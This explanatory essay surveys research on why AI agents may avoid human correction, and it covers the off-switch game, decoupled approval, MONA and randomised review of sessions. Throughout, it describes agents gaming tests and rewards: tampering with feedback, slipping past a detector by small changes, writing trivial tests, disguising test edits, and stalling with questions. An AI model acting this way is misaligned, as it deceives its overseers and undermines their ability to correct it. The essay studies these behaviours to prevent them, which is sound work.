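*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small amount of human error can remove an agent's incentive to ask before acting. In its example, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel whose value to the user could be anywhere from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user always answers accurately. If the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better.

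The off-switch game appeals to designers partly because they don't have to specify the user's wishes correctly in advance. Neth points out that once people can give misleading answers, whether the agent defers depends on its initial beliefs about those wishes, and those beliefs may be just as hard to specify. He also distinguishes listening from deferring. An agent could benefit from hearing the user's answer and still do better, by its own estimate, if it were free to ignore that answer.

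*The Veto Variable* reports an argument by Milli and colleagues that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person's preferences can serve that person better than an agent that always obeys. But an agent with a bad model would be just as ready to overrule the user.

Even when the user is perfectly rational, an agent may have an incentive to avoid correction if it knows things the user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the deletion code was written for.

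| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by asking only about code written for version 2.0. It runs code written for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst outcome is a harmless failure.

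The assistant could remedy this by telling the user which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can tell the user everything it observes, it can always defer without loss. But partial communication can make it defer less, and so can giving the user more information. A permission request that shows the full command and its likely effects is therefore safer than one with a short summary, as long as the user reads it.

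The game also leaves out the downside of asking. At 95% confidence in the parser example, asking gains half a point even if the programmer never errs, so asking would do more harm than good if interrupting the programmer did one point of harm. More fundamentally, the agent in the game already aims to do what the user wants. An agent trained on an intervention penalty has a different aim, so uncertainty about the user's wishes won't make it welcome corrections.

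### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Some designs weaken the link between an agent's behaviour and the feedback on it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, have the policy pick two actions independently in each state. The agent carries out one of them, a, and the supervisor judges the other, k. Training changes only the probability of the judged action:

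Δθ = α · d̃ · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here d̃ is the feedback as the agent receives it. Suppose action a distorts the feedback by adding a large bonus to whatever the supervisor says. The bonus goes to k, which the policy chose independently, so on average it doesn't make a more likely.

The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks in that world recorded the feedback the agent received, so the agent could raise its own score by moving the blocks.

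| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with feedback out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval of single actions, and judging a separate action reduced tampering further. The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to escape detection by moving the blocks a little at a time. The detector had been accurate on an earlier agent. A penalty for visible test edits could likewise teach a coding agent to make less visible ones.

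These results come from two training runs per method, with a neural network standing in for the human supervisor. The theory also assumes that tampering affects the feedback on every action equally, so it doesn't cover an action that improves only its own feedback, such as editing a test and describing the edit as a formatting change.

For coding agents, the main drawback is that ordinary corrections don't fit the method, since users respond to what the agent did. The developer would need people to judge actions the agent didn't take and predict their effects. A permission request is a simpler way to avoid part of the problem, because the user judges the action before it can influence the judgement.

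### Approval without later reward

An agent can also prepare several steps ahead to avoid a correction, for example by splitting a test edit into small changes that each look harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive to do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, chooses

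π(s) = argmax [r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)]

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer. RLIF passes most of a penalty at step 14 back to step 13. Under MONA, nothing passes back, so the agent gains nothing there by preparing to escape a later correction.

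One of the experiments resembles the parser task. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them, earning a reward at each step if the tests were correct and if the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA version earned less reward but did much better on the thorough tests.

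MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. If rewriting the tests in one command looks acceptable to the overseer, the agent can still learn to do it. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the protection can fail if the overseer's approval depends on how the agent's actions turned out. After-turn pushback depends on outcomes in this way, so a developer could use it to teach an overseer what users want, but shouldn't use it directly as approval for the earlier steps.

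The method may also reduce performance, because the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In January 2025, the authors advised against using it on the systems of the time because they considered the risks from those systems limited. Agents now work for much longer without supervision, which strengthens the case for the method but also makes it harder for an overseer to judge each step.

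### Reviewing recordings

A developer can also collect judgements after the agent has finished. In *Parenting* (2019), people choose between recorded clips of an agent's behaviour. The developer decides which clips to show, so the agent can't avoid being judged by acting quickly or waiting until the user is away. Reviewers can also pause on a command that appeared for only a second in the live session. But the agent can still learn to look good on the recording, and a short clip may leave out the consequences of what it shows. Reviewers' time also costs money, and a review comes too late to prevent damage.

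Clips from sessions that nobody interrupted are especially useful, since those sessions contain the mistakes users missed. Leike and colleagues suggest randomised inspections to make an agent behave as if its supervisor were always present, though they didn't test the idea. The agent must not be able to tell which sessions will be reviewed, so the developer should choose them after the work is done.

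How heavily the developer counts the mistakes found in review matters a great deal. Suppose a live correction carries a penalty of 1. If the user notices a flaw with probability d, its expected penalty is

d + (1 − d) · q · a · w

where q is the share of uninterrupted sessions that reviewers check, a is the probability that they find the flaw, and w is the penalty when they do. If q · a · w equals 1, the expected penalty is 1 whatever the value of d, so the agent gains nothing by hiding flaws from the user. With reviewers checking 2% of sessions and finding 80% of flaws, w has to be 62.5.

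| | Expected penalty, visible edit | Expected penalty, quick command |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2% reviewed, w = 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 2% reviewed, w = 62.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, but reviewers find only 40% of quick commands | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Occasional review with ordinary penalties hardly changes the incentive to avoid correction. Making the penalties much larger fixes this on average but makes training noisy, because a single problem found in review then counts as much as dozens of live corrections. A developer might do better to use the reviewed sessions to improve the reward model, which can then check every session. The last row of the table shows that reviewers also need better tools than users have.

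Random review can also help developers decide whether to release a new version. If 10% of uninterrupted sessions contain a serious mistake, reviewing 400 randomly chosen ones is enough to estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points. A new version that draws fewer corrections but has a higher rate of hidden mistakes is probably harder to supervise than the old one.

### Tracking questions and unfinished work

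Reviewers who look only for mistakes will miss work that an agent never attempted. Developers also need to track how often the agent completes tasks, edits files and asks questions. Cursor found through such monitoring that Composer was asking questions to put off risky edits. Comparisons between versions should use a fixed set of tasks, because users may give a more capable agent harder work.

When an agent starts asking more questions, it is hard to tell from the count alone whether they are needed, since some requests are ambiguous. A better test is to restart the agent from a copy of the session at the point where it asked, and give it each plausible answer. If it does the same thing every time, the question only caused delay. This takes extra computing, but a developer can run the test on a small random sample of questions.

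Keeping some of these measures out of the reward is safer. An agent rewarded for completing tasks can learn to declare them complete too early, and one penalized for every question can learn to guess. If the developer uses a measure only to decide whether to release a version, training on individual sessions doesn't push the agent to game it, although repeatedly choosing the version with the best figures can still favor agents that do.
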